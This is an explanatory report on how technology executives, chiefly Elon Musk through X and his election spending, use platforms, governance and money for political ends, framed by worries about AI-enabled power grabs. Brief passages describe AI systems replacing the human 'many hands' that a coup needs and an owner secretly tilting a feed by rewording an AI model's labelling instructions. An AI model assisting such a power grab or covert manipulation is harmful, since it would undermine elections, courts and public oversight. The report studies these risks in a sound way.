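# How Technology Executives Have Used Their Companies and Platforms for Political Ends

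## The means executives have and how to read their record

Like other rich people and large firms, the heads of large technology companies lobby, make political donations and endorse candidates. Some also run services through which hundreds of millions of people read news, talk or travel, and a few have held government posts. Since about 2020 they have used these positions in elections, in disputes over legislation and in wars. Some now lead AI companies (the developers of the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). What does executives' political conduct so far suggest about what the leaders of AI companies might do?

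Researchers worry about these leaders in particular because AI could give them powers that no platform owner has had. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme outcome in which one country, company or person holds almost all global power, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. Companies have held state power before. Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management recalls in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) that the British East India Company taxed and ruled much of India with an army of some 260,000 men. A company with sufficiently capable AI might not need a comparable human force. Researchers fear a power grab, in which someone takes control of a state, or gains comparable power, by illegitimate means. Lawful lobbying and campaigning are not power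 grabs, so executives' ordinary politics is only indirect evidence about this danger. It shows what they were willing to do with the means they had and what stopped them.

Some leaders of AI companies have political records of their own, which are evidence about them personally. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026, and xAI had bought the social network X the year before, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and also develops AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have much shorter political records. What Musk or Zuckerberg did is evidence about the temptations of Altman's and Amodei's position, but much weaker evidence about Altman and Amodei themselves.

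Publicity also skews the sample, because executives who could have tilted a social network towards a candidate made no news if they left it alone or kept the tilting secret. Well-known cases can therefore show what is possible and what obstacles executives faced, but not how often executives abuse such chances.

### Five means of influence

The political tool most specific to technology executives is the reach of a platform they own, an online service where many people publish, communicate or trade under rules the owner sets. The owner decides which posts to allow, which accounts to suspend and how widely posts spread. The owner can also speak directly to the audience, as Musk has done on X since he bought it in 2022, when it was called Twitter.

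A company can also campaign through its product by showing a political message to people who opened the product for something else. A ride-hailing company, for instance, can show passengers an appeal against a bill when they order a car. The appeal costs the company almost nothing and directly reaches the people who would miss the service.

Refusing or withdrawing a service works when the customer can't quickly replace it. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models to power fully autonomous weapons, and Mukunda describes the company and the department as "at war" over it.

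Executives can also spend money on elections. According to Mukunda, AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single primary for the US House of Representatives, in New York's 12th district.

The remaining means is public office, which gives an executive some of the state's authority, sometimes over agencies that regulate the executive's company or buy from it. Musk worked for the Trump administration in 2025 while still running his companies.

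These means differ in how much of a trace they leave. Campaign money mostly leaves filings, and public office brings rules on conflicts of interest, but a change to the software behind a social network may be invisible to outsiders. They also differ in whose consent they need. Executives can spend their own fortunes as they like, but a platform, product or contract belongs to the company, and how they can use it depends a good deal on whether anyone there can overrule the person at the top.

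### Who inside a company can refuse

In an ordinary company each share carries one vote, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Founder control lets one person make a company's decisions without owning most of it, usually through a second class of shares with extra votes.

Meta is the standard example. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, lists about 2,196 million Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each. Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of the Class B shares. That gives him 60.8% of the roughly 5.62 billion votes, although his stake is about 13.5% of all shares. He would still have a majority if every other shareholder voted against him.

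A shareholder proposal on Meta's dual-class structure won 26.5% of the vote in May 2026, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, as the board recommended, at least two thirds of the other votes were in favor. Shareholders had earlier proposed a report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI, a politically important subject. The Illinois State Treasurer's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) estimates that this proposal and several others from 2024 and 2025, all of which failed, had majority support among holders of ordinary shares, again assuming that Zuckerberg followed management's recommendations.

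Meta's board defends the structure by saying it lets management think about the long term, and share prices offer some support for the idea. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports a finding by the finance professor Jay Ritter that, since 1980, technology companies that went public with two or more share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had such a structure. Many large investors dispute that it improves returns in the longer run. Even if it does, it can leave nobody able to stop the founder from using the company for a political cause.

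SpaceX's June 2026 filing went further. Its terms would give Musk about 82% of the votes after the share sale, which the company completed that month. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected that only the holders of Class B shares could remove Musk from his posts, and that he controlled those shares himself. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that the boards of other dual-class companies typically keep at least the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive. The Council's letter also objected to bylaws that would send shareholder disputes to a Texas business court or private arbitration and bar class actions.

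Anthropic proposed a different arrangement in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a single share, held jointly by its seven co-founders, 50.1% of the vote on most matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. This is not founder control in the strict sense, because no one person has control. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, Lichtenberg explains, their share votes in proportion to the public's votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

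Voting power determines who can dismiss the chief executive, but the chief executive still needs employees to carry out orders. The people told to change the code, send the message to users or cut off the customer can object, stall, resign or call a journalist. Where the board cannot stop the chief executive, employees are the main check left inside the company.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, makes this argument about power in general. Illegitimate attempts to seize power have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and have failed when enough of them refused. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. AI companies have already begun this change by delegating a growing share of their research to AI agents, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes. Anthropic wants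 Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even when the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution states Anthropic's intent, but the company can rewrite it, and according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, no leading company has a clear method for training models that reliably behave as their developers intend.

### Money in American elections

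US federal law caps what a person may give to a candidate and bars corporations from giving to federal candidates. Two court rulings in 2010 created a major way around both limits. In January, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections. Later that year, a federal appeals court struck down the limits on gifts to groups that only spend independently of candidates. USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* traces the origin of super PACs to that case.

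A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The FEC, the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law, allows it to take money from corporations, unions, individuals and other committees. Its spending must be independent, which, according to *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, means that it may not be made in cooperation with a candidate, a campaign or a party, or at the request or suggestion of one. A billionaire may therefore pay for every television advertisement that helps a candidate, as long as the two sides do not plan them together.

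Super PACs must report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* adds that the reports do not necessarily reveal the original source of the money. One reason is that nonprofits classified as social welfare organizations under US tax law generally need not name their donors publicly. These groups may take part in politics as long as it is not their main purpose. If an executive gives to one of them and it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the nonprofit as the donor. An executive's absence from the filings is therefore weak evidence that the executive gave nothing.

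### Feed algorithms and audits

A social network's feed is the list of posts a user sees. A chronological feed shows every post from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Most large platforms instead use a feed algorithm, software that selects and orders the posts for each user. It typically predicts how likely the user is to react to a post in various ways, weights each prediction by the kind of reaction, and adds up the weighted predictions.

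Suppose the software that ranks posts counts a like as 1 point and a reply as 10. If it expects a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, the post scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.3. Another post, with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, scores 0.2 and appears lower down. If an engineer then doubles every score for the second post's author, that post scores 0.4 and appears above the first, and neither the user nor the first post's author can tell. These numbers are invented, but real ranking software can be adjusted this way. A change can also have political effects without singling anyone out. For example, a higher weight on replies favors posts that start quarrels, even if the engineers didn't intend it.

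Amplification is the extra visibility that a feed algorithm gives a post or account, compared with a chronological feed. Outsiders try to measure it through audits, which are studies that infer how a platform or model behaves from its outputs, its code or test accounts. An auditor may set up new accounts and record what the platform shows them, compare both kinds of feed for the same real users, read whatever code the company has published, or look for a sudden jump in one account's views. Each method has limits. New accounts do not behave like real users, published code may leave out the weights that matter, and views also jump when there is big news. Amplification alone is also weak evidence of intent, since an algorithm that rewards replies will promote a provocative politician without anyone ordering it. Finding out who ordered a change, and why, generally requires documents or a witness.

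### Three aims that look alike

An executive who acts politically may be serving the company's commercial interest, pursuing personal political convictions, or trying to stay on good terms with a government. Knowing the motive helps predict what the executive will do next. Someone who acts for commercial reasons should stop when it hurts the business, whereas someone with a cause may carry on at a loss. An executive who mainly wants to please the government will change direction when the government changes, and is more worrying as an accomplice in someone else's power grab than as the leader of one.

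The three motives are hard to tell apart because they usually favor the same action. For example, a chief executive may pay for advertisements against an AI safety bill that would cost the company money. The executive may also sincerely think the bill is bad for the country, and the president may dislike it too. Any one of these motives would be enough to explain the advertisements. Motives are even harder to identify because governments and AI companies need each other. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended the 2026 summit of the G7 group of rich democracies because, by Mukunda's account, its leaders considered them too important to leave out. An executive who makes a friendly gesture in that setting may not know whether it is courtship, conviction or good business.

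The most useful evidence comes from cases where an executive's possible aims would lead to different actions. Conduct that drives away customers suggests conviction. A change of position right after an election suggests a wish to please the winner, although the executive may have held the new view all along and only then chosen to state it. Private messages help when a court case or a leak has made them public. Executives' own explanations deserve weight because nobody else has direct knowledge of their reasons, but they have an interest in giving the most respectable one. It helps somewhat to know whether the money was the company's or the executive's own, though the two are harder to tell apart when a founder controls the company.

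### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each case:

1. Which of the five means did the executive use?
2. For what aim?
3. Was it lawful and open?
4. What limited it?

Whether conduct is lawful and whether it is open are separate questions. A platform owner may break no law by quietly raising the visibility of a favored politician, and money can lawfully and secretly reach a campaign through a nonprofit. Anthropic gives its models a somewhat more detailed set of tests for judging whether a use of power is legitimate: whether the process is widely recognized as fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as elections, courts and a free press, and whether the action is done openly. As an AI company, Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the tests are fairly conventional and apply to its own leaders as well as to anyone else.

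The evidence will support some answers more firmly than others. A court finding, a filing or an admission can establish a fact. A claim made in a lawsuit or by an anonymous former employee is an allegation, though it may be true. An audit that finds a jump in one account's views supports an inference about the cause, but how strongly depends on how well the auditor has ruled out other causes.

When an executive's political effort falls short, it matters whether somebody restrained the executive or the means did not work well. Judges, directors, employees, customers and rival companies can all restrain an executive, but each might or might not be able to restrain the head of an AI company. If an advertising campaign fails to move voters, nobody has restrained its sponsor, and a more persuasive technology could succeed.

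## Elon Musk's ownership of X and what its feed shows

Elon Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy Twitter for about $44 billion. He tried to withdraw that summer, Twitter sued to hold him to the contract, and he completed the purchase at the end of October. He took the company private and made himself its only director, so he did not even face dissenting public shareholders, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. He renamed the network X in July 2023.

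Musk presented his purchase of Twitter as a public service. At the TED conference in April 2022, he said that civilization needed a platform that people of all views could trust, and that he did not care about the economics. In October he told advertisers that he wanted a common "digital town square". He had also written in April that Twitter had to be politically neutral to deserve public trust, which he said meant in practice upsetting the far right and the far left equally.

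Musk dismissed Twitter's top executives when he took over and about half of its roughly 7,500 employees a week later, saying the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Many others left after he told them to commit to long hours or go, and in April 2023 he told the BBC that about 1,500 remained. The service kept running, but the company lost people whose job was to raise objections, including nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team, which had helped publish Twitter's own research on political bias in its feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company also cut its trust and safety team, which was perhaps best placed to deal with abuse on the platform.

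### The boost to Musk's own posts

The best-documented use of the feed for Musk's benefit had little to do with party politics. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, Musk posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles, but a similar post by President Joe Biden got more views. At 2:36 the next morning, Musk's cousin James urgently asked Twitter's engineers for help with "engagement across the platform", according to *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, a report by the technology newsletter Platformer based on interviews and internal documents.

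Nickels (2023), in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*, summarizes the further allegation that about 80 engineers worked on the problem and deployed code that boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000, so that more than 90% of his 128.9 million followers would see them. Platformer's *The secret list of Twitter VIPs getting boosted over everyone else* traces the story back to December 2022, when Musk suspected that the ranking software was suppressing his posts. An engineer drew up a list of a few dozen prominent accounts to monitor how changes to the software affected them.

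Musk called the reports false on February 17 and said that the algorithm was under continual revision (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024, *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*). He had announced changes to it from February 9 onwards. Nobody disputes that engineers altered the algorithm that week, and the dispute is over whether they did so for Musk's account in particular. Musk also posted a picture of one woman, labeled "Elon's tweets", forcibly bottle-feeding another, labeled "Twitter". Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two Australian media researchers, take the picture as apparent confirmation of the reports, but it could also have been a joke about the complaints.

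Data that outsiders were collecting at the time fit the allegation better than the denial. Timothy Graham found that views of Musk's posts rose 737% in the hours when the change reportedly took effect, according to Nickels. Gravino and colleagues compared views of Musk's and Biden's posts with those from the first week of February. From February 13 to 16, Musk's running average reached four standard deviations above its earlier level, far outside the normal variation, while Biden's showed no such rise. The share of viewers who liked Musk's posts did not change. That share should have risen if his posts had suddenly become more interesting, so the software seems to have just shown them to more people.

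*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of the platform's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Between February 11 and 27, the researchers recruited 806 American users, many of whom took part more than once. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts in each person's algorithmic feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Musk's posts appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the algorithmic ones, an increase of 1,236, and made up roughly 8% of the posts participants saw in their algorithmic feeds. Popular accounts usually gain from an algorithm that rewards popularity, but the next largest increase was only 144, for Ron Filipkowski, a former prosecutor known for criticizing conservatives.

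A special boost for Musk is therefore very likely. The evidence that he ordered it comes only from Platformer's sources and documents. If the account is right, he used his control of the platform to win a contest for attention over a football game, which suggests he would readily do it again over something he cared about more.

The extra visibility spread beyond Twitter. Gravino and colleagues tracked how often words from Musk's posts later appeared in posts about him on other networks. This frequency rose 70% on Instagram and 62% on Facebook during the days of high visibility, compared with the week before. On February 15, #BlockElon became the top trend on Twitter, and many who used it stopped sharing Musk's posts. The abnormal visibility faded after about four days. Nobody has established whether the backlash, the press coverage or a technical correction ended it.

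### Musk's attention and the right's advantage

Boosting Musk's own account is more political if X also boosts the people he favors. Efstratiou and colleagues looked for this effect in data collected by Milli and colleagues. Most of the participants leaned left, so they matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 left-leaning participants of similar age, education and other characteristics. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. The president's official account, which ranked second in both, appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 algorithmic ones. Right-wing commentators such as Jack Posobiec were among those who gained the most exposure in the algorithmic feed, while the accounts that lost exposure mostly belonged to news organizations.

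The researchers then examined 2,667 accounts to see which traits predicted wider reach. The strongest predictor was whether Musk had replied to an account or reposted it since he bought the company. Such accounts reached on average 1.5 more of the 376 users, other things being equal. Accounts that stirred up conflict also reached more users. After the researchers allowed for Musk's attention, posting style, verification and a few other traits, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still did worse.

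Part of this suggests that the algorithm was not politically biased, because right-leaning accounts stirred conflict more often, in an average of 30% of their posts compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts. But Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as chance would predict, and with only 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many as chance would predict. Controlling for his attention therefore excludes one way he may have helped the right, so the result does not show that his politics made no difference.

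Musk's replies may have increased these accounts' reach, or he may have replied to accounts that the algorithm was already showing to everyone, including him. The data cannot establish which, because they cover about two weeks and his replies were not randomly assigned.

### The jump in July 2024

On July 13, 2024, during the presidential campaign, a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed Trump the same day. Graham and Andrejevic examined posts by Musk and other prominent political accounts from January 1 to October 25 and found a sudden change in engagement in mid-July. After that, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, compared with 57% for the other accounts. Reposts of his posts rose by 238%, compared with 152%, and likes rose by 186%, compared with 130%.

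*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes how the researchers used a statistical test to find when the series changed, then compared Musk's gain with that of the other accounts over the same period. By this measure, his posts each received about 6.4 million extra views. A second comparison, between five Republican-leaning and five Democratic-leaning accounts, gave a weaker result. The Republican-leaning accounts gained about 950,000 additional views per post after the change, but reposts showed no significant difference between the parties.

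Subtracting the gains of other accounts removes whatever affected everybody, such as a general rush to X after the shooting. Musk claimed extraordinary usage two days after it, though MediaPost's *X Touts Misleading Engagement Stats, Ad Buys See 'Drastic Drops'* cites outside data for June that cast doubt on his figures. The subtraction does not remove anything that affected Musk alone, and a great deal did. Musk, one of the richest men in the world, endorsed Trump within hours of the shooting and then campaigned for him for months, which gave both Trump's supporters and his opponents a new reason to read Musk's posts.

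*Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a critique on the blog Pixel Envy, notes that the paper never mentions the assassination attempt. It also objects that the accounts were few and hard to compare, because the Democratic-leaning ones belonged to politicians and the Republican-leaning ones to commentators and Trump's eldest son. Gizmodo's *Researchers Claim to Pinpoint Exact Date* adds that right-wing material had been gaining ground on X long before the shooting.

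Graham and Andrejevic's percentages can be used as a rough test of whether X boosted Musk's posts in July 2024. Views rose by 138% and likes by 186%, so likes per view rose by about a fifth. Likes per view had stayed flat in February 2023, when software had apparently pushed his posts at people. The increase in 2024 suggests that his audience had become keener, as one would expect after the endorsement. X could also have boosted his posts, because their views still grew more than those of the other accounts. Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody can be sure without inside access to the company. The evidence for a deliberate change in July 2024 is much weaker than the evidence for the one in February 2023.

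### What new accounts saw before the election

In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) avoided the problem of Musk's changing fame by studying what X recommended to 120 accounts they had created. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and Democrats, 30 followed right-leaning media and Republicans, 30 followed a balanced mix and 30 followed nobody. Between October 2 and November 19, 2024, they collected 9.79 million posts from these accounts' algorithmic feeds. They looked only at posts from people the accounts did not follow, and gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed.

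Test accounts that followed nobody were shown more right-leaning content than left-leaning content. Among the 20 authors X showed them most, right-leaning authors received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. Balanced accounts saw a roughly even mix, while partisan accounts mostly saw their own side. In the feeds of left-leaning accounts, Musk's visibility fell further below its level in the balanced feeds than any other author's. This is evidence against X pushing his posts equally to all users in the weeks around the election, but it does not rule out a general boost that the software then reduced for left-leaning accounts.

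The tilt in new users' feeds cannot come from their own preferences, because they have not yet chosen anything, but it may come from other users' preferences. If right-leaning authors were by then the most popular on X, an algorithm that shows newcomers what is popular would produce the same tilt without anyone intending it. The test accounts also never liked or clicked on anything, unlike most real users.

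### Whether the feed changes opinions

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports an experiment on whether X's algorithmic feed changes users' political views or behavior. The researchers ran it without X's cooperation. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed each person normally used. About 76% used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

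This design contains two experiments. In one, some users of the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and in the other, some users of the algorithm switched it off. The researchers compared each group with similar people who kept their original feed setting. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets to show roughly how large or small the true effect could be given the data.

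| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
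| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist | +2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | −0.7 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off had no statistically detectable effect on any of these outcomes. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The separate effects were 0.11 on policy priorities (0.02 to 0.20), 0.08 on views of the Trump investigations (0.01 to 0.16) and 0.12 on pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine (0.03 to 0.21).

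Switching the algorithm on or off did not change which party people identified with or make them dislike the other party more. On a combined measure of the two, the effect of switching it on was −0.004 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Party loyalties are more stable than opinions about the news, and the experiment lasted only seven weeks. It did not measure votes.

The posts people saw suggest why switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off did not. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts under both settings for 784 participants at the start and 599 at the end. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. It reduced posts by news organizations by 58% and increased posts by political activists by 27%. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing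 in a chronological feed. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably made such choices already, so turning it off did not undo them. This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had not. They were somewhat older and better educated, for instance. The difference between the effects of the two switches remained after the researchers adjusted for such traits, but they could not adjust for personality. The finding also rests on the roughly 1,200 participants who had started on the chronological feed, and several of the confidence intervals come close to zero. The effect seems to have been concentrated among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats changed little.

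This experiment is the best evidence that X's feed can change political opinions, but it does not show that Musk intended it to. It ran in the summer of 2023, about a year before he endorsed Trump. It compared X's algorithmic feed with a chronological one, not with the algorithm Twitter used before he bought it. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, so an algorithm that ranked posts only by popularity could have produced the conservative tilt. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in the algorithmic feed. They made up 33% of what participants saw, and conservative posts made up 17%.

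Someone who set out to change political feelings could perhaps have a larger effect. In a 2025 experiment that Graham describes, researchers re-ranked X feeds so that people saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy. Their feelings towards political opponents shifted by more than two points on a scale from 0 to 100, a change that normally takes about three years.

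### The tilt before Musk

Twitter's algorithm already favored the right before Elon Musk bought the company. When Twitter introduced the algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed, which gave its researchers an unusually large experiment. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared the reach of posts by legislators in seven countries with and without the algorithm between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one, and in Germany there was no significant difference. In Canada, it increased the reach of the Conservatives' posts by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In Britain, it increased the Conservatives' reach by 176% and Labour's by 112%.

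The advantage disappeared when the researchers looked at individual politicians, whose party did not predict how much the algorithm amplified them. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. If the algorithm gives ten politicians 1,000 extra readers each, the party as a whole gains 10,000 readers if they are all different people, but only 1,000 if they are the same ones. The researchers did not determine what caused the difference between parties. They found that the algorithm generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

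The feed still had a rightward tilt around the time of Musk's purchase. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, ran test accounts during the American midterm elections of November 2022, before Musk made major changes to the platform. The algorithm moved the feed slightly to the right for accounts of every political leaning, although whom an account followed mattered more. Because Musk inherited this tilt, a similar one in 2023 or 2024 is not in itself a sign of his influence, but the special treatment of his own account is harder to explain without his involvement.

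A platform can help the left overall even if its algorithmic feed is to the right of its chronological one. Twitter's users were mostly liberal, and so was much of what they posted. The economists Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz estimated Twitter's overall effect on American voting in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*. They used the 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas, where Twitter became popular. The home counties of early users who attended had more Twitter users for years afterwards, for reasons unrelated to politics. In those counties, Trump did somewhat worse in 2016 and 2020 than he otherwise would have, apparently because moderates turned against him. Twitter had little effect on congressional elections or earlier presidential ones.

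This partly supports Musk's complaint that the old Twitter was not neutral, though the cause seems to have been who used it rather than how the company ranked posts. It also suggests that an owner could have more influence by changing who joins and leaves than by adjusting the ranking. Musk brought back banned right-wing figures, and many left-leaning users moved to rival networks after the 2024 election. No comparable estimate exists for an election under his ownership.

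### What the published code leaves out

Musk's answer to suspicions about the feed was that anyone could read the code. He had talked about publishing it since his bid for the company, as Techdirt recalls, and X released much of it on March 31, 2023. Musk said then that anyone interested could work out "with reasonable accuracy" what X would probably show to users. He also said the algorithm would change every day or two, but after updating the published code in July 2023, X did not update it again until September 2025, so nobody could use it to check what happened in July 2024.

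In a November 2026 study, Bekavac and Mayer made the most thorough attempt to test Musk's claim. The release has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from beginning to end, so they started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code to whatever produced it. In 13 places they could trace no further because the live code depends on something X had not published, such as a model, a list or a setting.

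The published code omits the most important parts. The models that predict users' reactions are absent, and all 30 weights for combining the predictions appear as zero, with the real values set elsewhere. Readers can see that X predicts replies and likes, but not how much each counts. Documents from 2023, by contrast, showed that a reply then counted 27 times as much as a like.

Published code can mislead in other ways. The 2023 release multiplied paying subscribers' scores by four for users who followed them and by two for others. X no longer uses those multipliers, but its ranking model still receives an author's subscription status and may rank subscribers higher because of it. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings from code X has stopped using, which a less careful reader could have mistaken for current practice. Efstratiou and colleagues note that the 2023 code also labeled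 whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. They think the labels were probably for testing and monitoring, which would fit Platformer's account that engineers watched a list of prominent users.

The 2025 release added an obstacle by connecting the feed to Grok, the AI model developed by Musk's company xAI. When this feature is on, Grok attaches 13 kinds of information to each post, including whether it is spam, whether it is low quality, and whether it leans left, right or neither. The software can use some of this information to remove posts from the feed, and it passes some to the model that ranks them. According to a comment in the code, the political label serves only to compile statistics and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the software can record how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts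 it has shown each user, and outsiders cannot see what other systems do with those records.

Grok's labels are harder to check than ordinary rules. Anyone can read the rule that removes posts older than 48 hours, but whether Grok labels a post low quality depends on a model and instructions that X has not released, and the same model may label the same post differently the next time. The published code would look the same even if Grok tended to mark one party's posts as spam. An owner could therefore tilt the feed by changing a few sentences of the model's instructions, without changing that code.

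It is uncertain how much X uses Grok's labels. The published settings leave them off by default, but X can turn them on in the live service. Musk said in May 2025 that a lightweight version of Grok would replace the recommendation algorithm. In January 2026, X published a rewritten version of its code, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyze. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

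### The European and French cases

The European Union can investigate what an owner does with a platform's feed, even if American law allows it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, including risks from how they rank posts. It also gives approved researchers the right to obtain non-public data.

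The European Commission, which enforces the act on the largest platforms, opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. Bekavac and Mayer explain that the fine had three grounds: the blue checkmark's design suggested that X had verified people who had merely paid for it, X's public record of advertisements had shortcomings, and researchers faced obstacles in getting access to data. None concerned political bias in the feed, but the obstacles to data access help explain why so much about the feed remains uncertain. Within months of the purchase, Twitter announced that it would end free access to the data service on which Graham and many other researchers relied.

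Musk dismissed the fine with an obscenity, and in February 2026 X challenged it before the EU's General Court. In January, the Commission had opened an investigation into the risks of Grok and extended its older case to X's recommendation systems, including the planned switch to one based on Grok.

French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in July 2025 into whether X had distorted the algorithm behind its feed for the purpose of foreign interference, after complaints from a member of parliament and a public official. X denied the accusation, called the case politically motivated and refused to hand over its algorithm. It also objected that one of the experts it expected to examine the algorithm, the mathematician David Chavalarias, had campaigned for people to leave X. The prosecutors later added allegations about Grok's output, and investigators searched X's Paris offices in February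 2026. Musk called the search a political attack.

Either case could produce internal evidence that the outside studies lack. The Commission can require X to explain the design and logic of its ranking, and investigators with a search warrant can look for any messages asking for the ranking to be changed.

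## Musk's money and endorsements in elections

Elon Musk spent roughly $800 million on the American elections of 2024 and 2026, nearly all of it for Republicans. He also endorsed parties and politicians abroad, mostly using his audience on X rather than his money. The presidential candidate he backed in 2024 won, but most of the candidates and parties he has backed since then have lost.

### 2024: hired canvassers and million-dollar checks

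In 2024 Musk spent more than $291 million on Donald Trump and other Republicans, according to *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026). Most of it went to America PAC, a super PAC that Musk founded that year. In March 2024 the FEC advised that the ban on super PACs coordinating with candidates did not cover door-to-door canvassing. Trump's campaign could therefore leave much of its canvassing to America PAC and share plans and data with it.

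America PAC built a large field operation in a few months by paying contractors, who hired canvassers. The paid canvassers lacked the commitment of volunteers. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that the canvassing software had flagged about a quarter of the group's recent door-knocks in Arizona and Nevada as suspicious, which may mean that some canvassers recorded visits they never made. Wired reported that a subcontractor drove canvassers around Michigan in the back of a rented moving van.

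America PAC also paid people to sign a petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. Only registered voters in the swing states could sign. The group first offered $47 for each signer someone recruited, then raised the offer to $100 in Pennsylvania and paid signers there too. On October 19, Musk announced that he would give $1 million to a randomly chosen signer every day until the election. America PAC got the contact details of likely Trump voters from the petition and free publicity from the prizes.

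Federal law forbids paying people to vote or to register. Musk's lawyers could argue that he was paying for signatures, but an unregistered Trump supporter had to register to qualify, and the Justice Department warned America PAC that the payments might be illegal. Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, sued to stop the payments, calling them an unlawful lottery. Musk's side told the court that America PAC picked people whose stories would make them good spokespeople, so chance played no part. On November 4, the day before the election, the judge let the payments continue. That defense helped prompt another lawsuit, in which a signer from Arizona claimed that Musk had tricked people into handing over their details for a prize they had no chance of winning. In August 2025, a federal judge in Texas allowed that case to proceed.

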